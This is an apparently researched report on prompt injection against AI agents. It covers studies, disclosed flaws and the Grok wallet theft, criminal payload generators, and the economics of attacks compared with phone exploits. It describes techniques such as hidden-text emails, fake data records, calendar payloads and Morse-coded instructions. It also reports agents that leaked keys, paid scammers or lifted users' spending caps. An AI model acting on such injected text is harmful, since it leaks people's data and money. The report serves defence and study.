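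Defences that examine the wording of an email did little against this attack. Four widely used spam and phishing detectors each flagged 6 to 11 of 120 emails. Adding warnings to the model's instructions, or having another model look for injections, still let 61% to 73% of attempts succeed. Defences that check an agent's actions before it carries them out worked much better. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a given task, cut the success rate from 73.5% to 26.7%. AlignmentCheck, which looks for signs that an agent has strayed from the user's goal, cut it to 37.5%. The researchers' own defence, which checks with the mail server whether a reported fault is real, stopped all 480 attempts, but they designed it specifically for this attack.

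Wu and colleagues notified 67 developers, of whom 22 acknowledged the risk. The flaws received 16 CVE numbers, but the developers had not fixed them by publication. Microsoft could repair EchoLeak for everyone from its own servers, but fixing these flaws depends on dozens of separate developers.

### Agents that start by themselves

Programmers on GitHub can set up an AI agent to start whenever someone opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Anyone with an account can open one on a public project. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed "Comment and Control", his name for an attack on such agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent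 as affected.

Guan explains, in an account reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), that the agents read titles and descriptions written by outsiders, treat them as part of the task and use their tools accordingly. In the simplest demonstration, described in *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Guan typed an instruction into the title of a pull request, and Claude Code Security Review posted a comment containing its own API key, the credential it uses to access a paid service. He could read the key on GitHub, so he needed no server to receive it.

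This is the clearest public example of a hijacked unattended agent. The attacker's own action started the agent, and nobody had to ask a question or approve anything. But by default, GitHub withholds such keys when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project, so the attack mainly threatens projects whose owners have set up the agent to receive them anyway.

In two cases from the same month, Capsule Security found that outsiders could use public forms to make agents built with Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce leak company data, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026). In the Microsoft case, ShareLeak, text entered in a SharePoint form could make the agent email customer data to the attacker. The Salesforce case, PipeLeak, involved a form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers.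 Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that both companies have fixed the flaws.

ShareLeak was probably an attack on an unattended agent, since submitting the form could set off the agent's actions. PipeLeak is harder to classify because an employee may have had to ask the agent to look at the enquiry. Claw Times reports that Salesforce responded by "remediating the specific scenario" and requiring human confirmation by default for agents' email actions, which suggests that the agent could previously send email without approval. Claw Times also makes the unconfirmed claim that Microsoft's January 2026 fix did not fully stop data from leaving.

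### False facts in place of false orders

In all the attacks on agents so far, the attacker wanted the model to follow an instruction or procedure. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that instead falsify the information the agent uses to carry out the user's instructions.

They divide what the model reads into three parts: I, the instructions from the developer and user; T, trusted data that the agent's own tools supply, such as an email's sender; and U, untrusted data that outsiders can write, such as the email's text. The attacker adds some text, A, to the untrusted part. If a false order works, the model responds much as it would if A belonged to the instructions:

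model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

If a false fact works, the model responds as if A came from a trusted tool:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

At the lamp shop, the order record is trusted data and the customer's ticket is untrusted. An attacker could write a ticket containing a fake order record for a $190 lamp that was bought with the attacker's card and arrived broken. The agent would refund $190 to that card. This would follow all the shop's rules, because the refund is under the limit, covers damaged goods and goes to the card on the record.

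This works because a language model has to infer where one record ends and the next begins. Ordinary software uses exact rules to find the boundaries and would treat the whole ticket as text, but a model may treat a fake boundary as real, even when the punctuation is wrong.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real products in three ways. A false entry in a product review made web agents click "Buy Now" when the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews. Coding agents ran a command recommended in a GitHub comment that appeared to come from a project maintainer. They also approved a pull request without reading the code because it included a false record of a code inspection. The first attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, and the other two worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic, Google and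 OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

Several of these products asked the user for approval before acting. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click but did not identify the button. The coding agents showed the command and their reasons for running it, but those reasons were based on the false data, so the request looked sound. These attacks needed a click to approve the action, although the user had no suspicious message to examine.

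The table sorts the cases by what the user had to do.

| Case | The user's part | Kind of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, first version | Asks a question, then opens a link | Click |
| EchoLeak, final version | Asks a question | Ordinary request |
| SearchLeak | Opens a link | Click |
| Email agents in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* | Asks the agent to process mail | Ordinary request in most cases |
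| Claude Code Security Review | Nothing | Unattended |
| ShareLeak | Probably nothing | Probably unattended |
| PipeLeak | Unclear | Ordinary request or unattended |
| False data, Antigravity and Nanobrowser | Asks for a summary of reviews | Ordinary request |
| False data, Claude in Chrome and the coding agents | Gives a task and approves an action | Click |

The last row depends on the coding agent's settings. If the owner turns off approvals, the same attack works once a user makes an ordinary request. If the agent is also set to start on a new pull request, the attack works without a user.

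### How often injections succeed on recent models

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the success rate varied widely with the type of attack. Choi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. There, 0.2% of the 935 attacks that tried to give the agent false orders succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the 108 that supplied false data. In Wu and colleagues' laboratory tests, the simplest injection succeeded in 3 of 80 attempts and the false fault notices in 58 of 80. All these figures are for single attempts with an attack prepared in advance.

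Other leading models were vulnerable to false data. Choi and colleagues gave six models one set of records at a time and asked simple questions about it, such as who wrote the first comment. When the records were in JSON, a common data format, the false data misled GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 34.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 31.3%. When the data described a web page, the rates were 100% for GPT-5.2 and 33.3% for each of the other two.

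Some of the gap between 0.2% for false orders and 49.1% for false facts may reflect training rather than an inherent difference in how well the attacks work. The 935 attacks with false orders came from a public collection, so developers have had time to train their models against similar ones, while the 108 attacks with false facts were new. Training against false facts may lower the 49.1% rate too, although that is harder, because an agent can refuse to take orders from an email but has to use the facts in it.

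The defences also handled false orders better than false data. An injection detector from Meta flagged 326 of the 935 attacks with false orders and none of the 108 with false data. The only defence that stopped all the false data was a strict version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts how the agent may use it. It cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%, a drop few businesses would accept.

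A low success rate therefore means little unless the developer also states what kind of attack was used and how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt independently has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 0.2% success rate, an attacker would have an 18% chance after 100 attempts and an 86% chance after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, and resending a failed email may achieve nothing. But the formula also leaves out an attacker's ability to learn from failures and revise the email, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's program did.

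All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones. The rates are better evidence of how much the attack method matters than of how any current product would perform.

### Why a laboratory success may not carry over

An attack that usually fools the model can still fail most of the time, because an attack on an unfamiliar agent has to get through several stages. Laboratory tests usually assume the early ones succeed. Suppose a malicious email has a 90% chance of reaching the mailbox, the agent has a 30% chance of retrieving it, the model has a 54% chance of following it, and there is a 50% chance that the agent has a way to send the data out. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.54 × 0.5, or about 7%. The 54% comes from the tests on email applications, and the other three numbers are invented for illustration.

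Repeating an attack helps only when the obstacle depends on chance. If the agent has no tool for sending email, every attempt to make it send one will fail. Wu and colleagues examined their 127 laboratory failures and found that in 7 the agent lacked the necessary tool or permission, in 12 it asked for confirmation or further authorisation, and in another 16 it carried out only part of the attack. The researchers had built these agents themselves and knew what tools they had, but an outside attacker may have to guess.

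The attacker also has to know how the agent's data is arranged. Choi and colleagues assume the attacker knows this, and say an attacker can often find out by running the same product or reading its source code. That is easy for a popular coding agent, but harder for one that a company built for itself and runs on its own servers. The "Buy Now" attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser because Atlas labels the buttons on a page with random codes, while the vulnerable agents numbered them in order. In the researchers' own tests on web pages, random codes cut the success rate to zero on all six models unless the attacker guessed the right code.

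Researchers in the laboratory also know what there is to steal. Wu and colleagues put billing records in the test mailboxes and wrote attacks that searched for them. A real attacker may get an agent to search for billing records in a mailbox that has none.

An outsider also learns very little from a failed attack. If EchoLeak's email produced no data, the attacker could not tell whether a filter had stopped it, Copilot had never retrieved it, the model had not followed its instructions or the page had not loaded the image. If anyone can buy the product, researchers and attackers can test each stage separately on their own accounts, as Aim Labs did with Copilot. But an attacker can test a company's private agent only on the real target, and each failed email stays in a mailbox where someone may find it.

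## What is being paid for prompt injection, and who is using it?

Criminals can rent tools that write prompt injections for about $150 a month, while brokers offer millions of dollars for a zero-click phone exploit. Nobody has shown that the rented tools work. People have also planted prompt injections on public websites, but many of the known ones are pranks, experiments or attempts at promotion. In the best-documented theft, in May 2026, someone used a coded message to make two AI systems hand over cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. Most of the money was later returned.

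Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks, including Proofpoint, Bitsight, Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. They benefit if customers think the threat is urgent. Their descriptions of particular payloads are more reliable than their forecasts, because the companies usually name the website and show the text.

### Generators for $150 a month

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) reports that sellers on closed criminal forums advertise four kinds of generator, which produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injection payloads. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

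The email generator hides a paragraph by writing it in white on a white background. The recipient sees an ordinary business message, but an assistant that processes the email also reads the hidden paragraph. The PDF sample looks like a standard non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to "stop everything" and send all spreadsheets to an email address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with the PDF, which contains no malicious code.

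The calendar generator comes closest to a zero-click phone attack, because its attack needs nothing from the victim if their assistant summarises new invitations automatically. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar even if they never accept it, and an assistant that summarises it also reads the payload, which is disguised as the meeting's agenda. In Proofpoint's sample, the payload instructs the assistant to upload data to a location the attacker controls and then delete the instruction.

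Sellers plan to deliver web page payloads through advertisements, as spyware suppliers already do. One sample hides its payload in an image's description, which browsers normally show only when the image can't load. The payload is an instruction to the agent to steal passwords from files on the user's computer.

Proofpoint considers it debatable whether an agent would act on the PDF's instruction, given where the text sits in the file. The instruction is also a blunt order unrelated to the user's task, and in Wu and colleagues' tests such orders worked far less often than false fault notices. The fake meeting agenda is more like those notices because it looks like something the assistant should read. Proofpoint told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers were still exploring and testing, and that it had found no specific attacks that used these tools.

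The $150 a month is an asking price, and Proofpoint doesn't report how many people pay it. It also differs from a broker's offer, because a broker buys an exploit that few others have, while the seller of a generator can rent the same program to many customers. A hundred subscribers would bring in $15,000 a month. They would be paying mainly for convenience, since hiding white text in an email takes no special skill and researchers had already described the trick publicly. The low price is therefore weak evidence of how much a successful attack on an agent would earn.

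Most of the AI products on these forums use AI to attack ordinary computers, whereas the generators attack the AI itself. Cybersecurity Dive also covers a study in which the security company Trellix found a service that plans ransomware attacks and a chatbot advertised as having no ethical limits. A count of "AI tools for sale" would combine both kinds of product.

### Why forum posts are a poor measure of attacks

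Bitsight, a company that sells information about security threats, tracked thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect a model to tools) rose 67% over that period, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*.

The 67% combines three subjects, only one of which is attacks on AI systems. Someone who mentions an agent may be using it to attack something else. One seller offered an autonomous hacking tool called MONST3R-AI that runs on stolen access keys, so the key's owner pays for the model. Another forum member had used a browser agent to break into a company's account on Notion, an online workspace. Forum members also discussed a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories,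 of which more than 800 posed as add-ons for AI agents. Those add-ons installed ordinary malware without using prompt injection.

The starting number also matters. A rise from 30 posts to 50 is 67%, and so is a rise from 3,000 to 5,000, but Help Net Security gives no count for either end of the period. Bitsight's *AI Man-in-the-Middle* acknowledges that AI-related signals from such sources are noisy. One of Bitsight's searches returned some clearly irrelevant results.

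A 67% rise in mentions of agents doesn't mean 67% more attacks on them, because the number of mentions can change without a matching change in attacks. Mentions of ransomware fell 49% on the same forums, but Bitsight thinks police takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of that fall.

The forums show that criminals currently want jailbreaks and access to commercial AI models. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, was the most discussed AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. Sophos' *AI security report 2026* (2026) found sellers offering access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. A stolen key has an obvious use and a buyer can test it in seconds, whereas the value of a prompt injection payload depends on whose agent reads it.

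### Payloads on public websites

Four studies looked for injections that someone had actually deployed. Google searched an archive of the public web. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, examined live sites. Unit 42 reported cases from its own monitoring, and Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* investigated two campaigns in detail.

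| Study | Sample and method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages, searched for known phrases, then sorted by Google's Gemini model and checked by people | Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 |
| Sewani, April 2026 | Live websites that contained one of four phrases, such as "If you are an LLM" | Ten payloads, two of which sought money |
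| Unit 42, March 2026 | Detections in the company's monitoring data | 12 cases described, using 22 techniques across the whole sample |
| Zscaler, July 2026 | Malicious websites the company came across | Two campaigns, one of which asked agents to pay |

None of the four studies identifies a victim. Their figures can't be added together, because some of the same sites appear in more than one study. A page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal is in both Sewani's and Unit 42's lists. A site designed to make agents buy running shoes is in Unit 42's list and among the sites Zscaler linked to the payment scam it described.

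Google had trouble separating attacks from writing about attacks. Most of the text that matched its search phrases came from research papers, blog posts and security articles. Unit 42's article would cause the same problem, since it opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the examples below. To filter out such text, Google used Gemini to assess whether each match fitted the rest of the page, and then had people do a final check.

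Many of the remaining payloads were harmless. Some website owners told AI assistants to change their tone, while others asked them to add context to summaries or promote a business. Some owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, and these were cruder than the methods researchers had already published. It concluded that attackers had not yet used that research on a large scale.

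The 32% increase applies only to the malicious category, and Google doesn't say how many pages that category contained. If it is small, a few prolific pranksters could have a large effect on the figure. The increase also compares two dates only three months apart, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

Sewani's ten payloads are similarly mixed. One is a hidden paragraph with instructions for AI systems to credit the site's author and keep inserting the word "cows". Another is a claim that copyright law forbids any answer about the page, with a suggestion to write a poem about corn instead. A third is a request for a secret API key, but it includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". Hacking contests use that word for the hidden text players must find, so this payload may be part of a game.

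It is harder to tell whether the $5,000 request was a serious attempt. Sewani argues that its exact sum, link and steps show that its author meant it for immediate use. But anyone can write an exact sum, and few people would let an agent send $5,000 to a stranger without approval. Sewani also suggests that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools, though website owners copying jokes from each other could also explain it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

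The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past an AI content check (9.5%). Unit 42 rates destruction as "critical" based on the harm it would do if the payload worked, not on how likely it is to work. One of its critical cases is a comment in a page's code that tells an AI reading the page to delete its database. Google also found commands to delete files and thought they were unlikely to succeed.

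The most businesslike case was an advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page had a fake discount, fabricated customer comments and 24 injection attempts, all meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the advertisement. The author hid the attempts with invisible characters, tiny text, several languages and code that assembled the message only after the page loaded. The author also labelled many of them by method.

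This scammer had a clear reason to use injection. An advertising company may check pages with an unattended AI system, and the scam earns nothing if the system rejects the page. The payload only had to make the system produce the word "approved", which is far easier than making an agent find and send a file. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a real advertising checker.

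All these searches are better at finding crude payloads than good ones. Google and Sewani looked for familiar phrases, which a skilled attacker would avoid. Such searches could miss Wu and colleagues' fault notices, which read like technical messages, and Choi and colleagues' false records, which contain no orders. The public web is also an unlikely place to find attacks on a particular company. Someone who wanted money from the lamp shop would send a ticket, which only the shop could see. The web studies therefore give a fair picture of casual experiments but very little evidence about targeted attacks.

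### A scam that asks agents for $3

The payment scam that Zscaler reported was better designed than most prompt injection payloads on the web. The scammers built a website for a Python library called requests-secure-v2 and filled it with search terms that a programmer with an installation problem might use. An agent searching for a solution would find what looked like the library's documentation. According to the page, the error came from a missing licence key, which cost $3.

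The site's creators put this claim where people don't normally see it, in text far off the edge of the screen and in the page's structured data, a standard summary that helps search engines work out what a page is about. Zscaler thinks some agents may trust structured data more than ordinary text. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and the site would then generate a fake key.

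The payload presents the payment as a step in the agent's task, just as Wu and colleagues' emails presented theft as a repair. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people typically give agents. But agents may not keep to those limits. In tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

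Zscaler built its own agent with a web browser and a payment tool, and ran it on 26 language models in a sealed test environment with no real money. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Llama models were old by 2026, but Gemini 3 Flash was much newer. Zscaler set no spending limit and told the agent to operate independently, which made payment easier than it would be in a cautious company. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it tested each model, so a model that didn't pay might do so on another attempt.

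The test gives a rough idea of the scam's economics. At $3 a payment, a scammer needs 50 payments to cover a generator's $150 monthly subscription. If 4 in 26 visiting agents pay, the site needs about 325 visits from agents that can spend money. The real number could be much higher or lower, because people don't use the 26 models equally.

There is no evidence that the site got its 50 payments. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that the wallet's owner had used it in earlier attacks. Card payments would not appear in the wallet. The site also showed its fake licence fee to human programmers, so even a matching payment might have come from a person.

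Zscaler connected the scam to ten code repositories under one GitHub account, each linked to a similar website. The sites offered, among other things, to settle copyright disputes and sell market analyses. The shared account is better evidence of organised activity than repeated wording.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to rank the fake site first and treat it as the official one. Zscaler gave the 26 models the page's content in three different settings:

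- With the real DeBank site also in front of them, no model trusted the fake.
- With other web sources but not the real site, only GPT-5.4 did.
- With the fake page alone, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Zscaler summarises this as 2 of 26 models failing, but no single setting fooled more than one model. The attack would have harmed a person rather than an agent, by getting an assistant to send them to a fake site.

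### The theft from Grok's wallet

The clearest confirmed loss involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted to the social network X. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's X account, and anything Grok posted could control it. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

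The attacker first sent the wallet an NFT, a unique digital item, which unlocked Bankr's tools for transferring money. The attacker then sent Grok a message in Morse code (OECD, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, 2026). Grok decoded it and posted the result. Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, treated the post as a command and within seconds sent the attacker three billion tokens of DRB, a minor cryptocurrency, without needing anyone's approval.

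An earlier version of Bankrbot refused to make transfers based on Grok's replies. Zealynx, a security firm, reports that Bankr's founder confirmed this and said the safeguard had been removed before launch. The attacker therefore didn't have to defeat a strong defence. Grok decoded a message when asked, as chatbots usually do, and the harm came from connecting its public posts to a wallet.

The theft is unusually easy to verify because a public blockchain records the transfer. Estimates of its value vary with the token price used. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* puts the value at $174,000 and reports that the attacker sold the tokens almost immediately. It also cites a Grok post describing the incident as prompt injection. The post is weak evidence, since a chatbot generates accounts of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other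 text, but Bankr's statements support it.

Bankr said 80% of the money had been returned and that it would discuss the other 20% with DRB's community. The disputed part was worth roughly $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says some of the tokens were reportedly kept as an informal reward for finding the flaw. It adds that the recovery depended on negotiation afterward, not on any limit set beforehand.

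This was fully an attack on unattended agents, because the attacker's own message started the process and both systems acted with no person watching. The setup was unusual, though. Few companies would let anyone who can influence a chatbot's public posts spend their money, so although the theft is strong evidence that such attacks can succeed, it does little to show that they are common.

### Losses that someone wrongly blamed on injection

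Lists of AI incidents can make thefts look more common than they are. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes the two campaigns Zscaler reported as "resulting in financial losses". Zscaler reported no losses. Its agent paid in a test that used no real money, and the payments to the scammer's wallet didn't match. The OECD labels its description as AI-generated, so the mistake probably came from an automated summary.

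In another case, an attacker took 55.5 ether from a wallet linked to AIXBT, an AI agent that deals with cryptocurrency. The attacker had broken into its operators' dashboard and queued two instructions to transfer the money. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* argues that this was not prompt injection in any meaningful sense, because someone with that access could have emptied the wallet in several other ways. The argument is sound, because the instructions came through the operators' own controls and the agent was not tricked into taking a stranger's text for its operators' orders.

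Agents can also lose money without any theft. Live Bitcoin News gives the example of an OpenAI developer's bot that sent away its entire $250,000 holding when it should not have. That alone doesn't show that an attacker was involved.

One web search and one search of news reports found no confirmed theft by prompt injection after May 2026, but even a longer search would miss many losses. A person who loses $3 to a fake licence fee may never notice, and a company whose agent leaks customer data may not find out or may not disclose it. WhatsApp and Apple can detect some phone attacks centrally and warn the victims. No company is known to issue similar warnings to the owners of hijacked agents, who have to find the evidence in their own logs.

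### Broker offers and rewards for reporting

None of the offers from Zerodium, Crowdfense and Operation Zero compared earlier is for an AI assistant or agent, so there is no broker price to compare with the criminals' $150. That comparison focused on phones, computers and network equipment, and could have missed an AI category on one of the lists. A broker can also buy privately for a customer without advertising. Governments could therefore still be interested in hijacking agents, even without a public price.

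Developers also pay for attacks so they can fix the flaws. Google invites outside researchers to test its products through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program. These rewards don't show what an attack is worth to a thief, just as Apple's payments don't match the brokers'. A researcher may accept much less because they can collect the reward without finding a victim, moving stolen money or risking prison.

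### Why most criminals still target people

Proofpoint found that criminals had changed their daily operations less than many security managers expected. They use AI to write phishing messages and run larger campaigns, but they still aim the messages at people. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little reason to change because tricking people still works so well. It expects more of them to attack AI systems as companies install more applications worth attacking.

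Proofpoint reported that it had not seen a wave of attacks on AI assistants. Its researcher Yaniv Miron said that most reporting on the subject came from research and speculation rather than real attacks, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). He also said that many of his colleagues believe it is "only a matter of time until that changes". The finding deserves more weight than the forecast because Proofpoint sells email security and would gain from reporting such a wave.

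There are some reasons to believe them. Google argues that AI systems used to be poor targets because a hijacked one often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably, and that newer systems can. It adds that attackers are using AI to automate their work, which makes attacks cheaper. On the forums, for example, one reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens, the units of text that models process, for a Chinese model called GLM, against an official price of $1.12. At that price, an attacker can have a program rewrite a payload hundreds of times for very little money.

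But the evidence that attacks are already increasing consists of one three-month comparison by Google, a count of forum posts and a few products that may not work. It would be more convincing if subscribers renewed, if sellers began to charge more for payloads with a record of success, or if victims reported losses that matched a known payload.

Criminals can also target people and agents at once. The fake library that Zscaler described charged both the same fee. The "military glasses" page used injection to reach human customers, and the phishing emails that Barracuda found in October 2026 carried hidden text to make an assistant vouch for them. In each case the scam could work without the injection, and adding it took its author almost no effort. If attacks on agents spread this way, the number of attacks on people need not fall.

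## What do the phone cases predict about investment in attacks on unattended agents?

The phone cases suggest that attackers will spend large sums on an attack only if it gives them access to something valuable and keeps working long enough to recover the cost. Few known attacks on unattended agents meet both conditions. The most likely result is an active trade in cheap injection payloads and a much smaller amount of expensive private research into attacks on agents that can send money or hold credentials for other systems.

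Others have compared attacks on AI agents to phone exploits, mostly to describe what a victim has to do. Zenity Labs' *AI Agents & 0-Click Exploits* uses the phone terms to separate two generations of AI products. It argues that assistants that only read data and answer questions suffer almost exclusively one-click attacks, whereas a hijacked agent with tools can send the data out by itself. Geeky Gadgets lists EchoLeak beside Pegasus and Stagefright, a flaw that let attackers run code on Android phones by sending a multimedia message. The video *Zero‑Click Attacks* instead says that attackers could use AI agents to find and exploit zero-click flaws in ordinary software. Sharing the term "zero-click" is a poor basis for predicting what attackers will spend, because phones and agents have only some of the relevant properties in common.

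### Phones and agents compared

| Property | Phones | Unattended agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' content | The phone decodes a message before its owner sees it | The agent reads a message and acts on it when it arrives |
| Access behind the reader | The whole phone, once further exploits break out of the sandbox | Whatever tools and data the owner has connected, with no further exploit |
| Cost and skill | Months of work by specialists | Minutes of writing, or an automated search costing tens of dollars |
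| Reliability | Can be high on the right software version, but may only cause a crash on others | From under 1% to more than half of attempts |
| Targets that one attack fits | Many phones running the same software | Many copies of a popular product, but perhaps only one private agent |
| Speed of a fix | Slow, because each owner has to install it | Immediate on a vendor's own servers, slow where companies run the software themselves |
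| Secrecy | The owner sees nothing, but a messaging company may detect the attack | Nobody is watching, but the payload may stay in a mailbox or log |
| Buyers | Governments, through spyware companies and brokers | Criminals who rent cheap tools, and no publicly known broker |

Much of the difference in cost arises because an agent's owner has already connected the tools an attacker wants. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, content from strangers and a way to communicate with the outside world. The lamp shop's agent needs all three to do its job, so an attacker who gets it to follow malicious instructions doesn't also have to escape a sandbox.

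Phone exploits take specialists much longer, though perhaps less time than the prices suggest. Project Zero (2026) built a zero-click exploit chain for Google's Pixel 9 that entered through an AI feature. Google Messages transcribes incoming audio before the owner opens it, which exposed a flawed audio decoder to anyone who could send a message. After about seven weeks of preparation, the team found the two flaws it needed in less than three days. It estimates that exploiting the decoder took eight person-weeks and that a basic exploit for the second flaw took three more weeks. Two protections were missing or ineffective on the phone, and the team thinks it would have needed at least about ten more weeks if both had been in place.

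An injection payload costs far less than a zero-click phone exploit, even against a well-defended model. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search on 80 of AgentDojo's simulated tasks. A program wrote an injection, checked the agent's response and revised the text, up to 800 times per task. The search hijacked an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 81.3% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues then trained the model against strong injections, which cut the rate to 8.8%, or seven tasks, and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90.

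Those averages leave out the searches that failed. A cheaper version of the same search costs less than $200 for all 80 tasks, even if every attempt fails. If it also succeeded on seven tasks, each success would cost under $29, including the cost of the failures. The defence was effective, but a successful attack still cost less than the $150 a month charged to rent a criminal's generator.

The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The program had access to the user's request and the data the agent was reading, and it could make many attempts. A successful attack on the trained model took 227 attempts on average, so someone attacking a company's private agent would have to send it hundreds of messages or build a copy to practise on.

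### Why a payload is hard to sell for much

Fixes reach phones much more slowly than they reach agents on a vendor's own servers. Project Zero reported the audio flaw on 26 June 2025, and the first Android phone received a fix 139 days later. Google's own Pixel received one 54 days after that. Hosting an agent mainly removes the wait between producing a fix and delivering it. The vendor still has to produce the fix, which took about four months for EchoLeak, nearly as long as the first Android fix took to arrive.

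A fix also tends to stop one attack without removing the underlying weakness. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 attacks and studies and observes that any particular text used to make a model break its rules works less well as vendors update their models and filters, but that some other text can still do it. For example, in 2025 researchers used a form for potential customers to make Salesforce's Agentforce leak sales data to an expired web address that Salesforce still trusted and anyone could buy for $5. PipeLeak, an attack on Agentforce disclosed in April 2026, entered through the same kind of form.

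Any one payload may therefore stop working soon, but a replacement is cheap. Nobody should pay $100,000 for a payload if an automated search can produce another for $35, however much the attack earns. Phone exploits, by contrast, are expensive to replace and to maintain. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that within 12 to 18 months, maintaining an exploit for the best-defended phones costs more than discovering and developing it did, because each update may break it.

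An attacker can't learn from the cheap search how a particular bank has set up its agent, which tools the agent has or whose messages it trusts. That knowledge could still sell for a high price. It might come from an insider or weeks of careful probing, and a rival could not easily reproduce it.

### What a mass campaign would earn

The price model for phone exploits, n × p × v minus running costs, also works for agents. Here n is the number of unattended agents that read the payload, p is the chance of success on each, and v is the attacker's gain from a success.

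Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails. One in a hundred reaches an unattended agent, the payload works on 2% of those agents, and each success brings in $100. The campaign returns

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × $100 = $200

All four numbers are invented. The $200 covers a $150 generator and leaves $50 for sending the emails and moving the money.

The result would vary widely between campaigns. If the payload has an independent 2% chance of working on each of 100 agents, it fails on all of them 13% of the time and works on exactly one 27% of the time. The criminal would lose money in both cases, which together make up about four campaigns in ten. Luck matters even more if the payload works almost every time on one product and never on the others, because the return then depends on how many of the 100 agents run that product.

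Apple now offers $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain. An attacker who spent that much on an injection and earned $100 per success would need 20,000 successes to recover the money, which would take 100 million emails at the same rates. The next table uses different assumptions for a campaign of 10,000 emails.

| Change | Expected successes | Return | Emails needed to recover $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
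| None | 2 | $200 | 100 million |
| 10% of emails reach an unattended agent | 20 | $2,000 | 10 million |
| The payload works on 0.2% of agents | 0.2 | $20 | 1 billion |
| The payload works on 54% of agents | 54 | $5,400 | 3.7 million |
| Each success brings in $3 | 2 | $6 | 3.3 billion |
| Each success brings in $1,000 | 2 | $2,000 | 10 million |
| 10% reach an agent, 20% work, $1,000 each | 200 | $200,000 | 100,000 |

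The 0.2% success rate comes from the earlier test of well-known false orders against GPT-5.2, and the 54% rate comes from the earlier test of false fault notices against email applications. The $3 is the fake licence fee from the scam that Zscaler found. No single change justifies spending $2 million on a payload for a campaign of this size. Even with every improvement combined, as in the last row, an attacker would need ten such campaigns to recover the $2 million.

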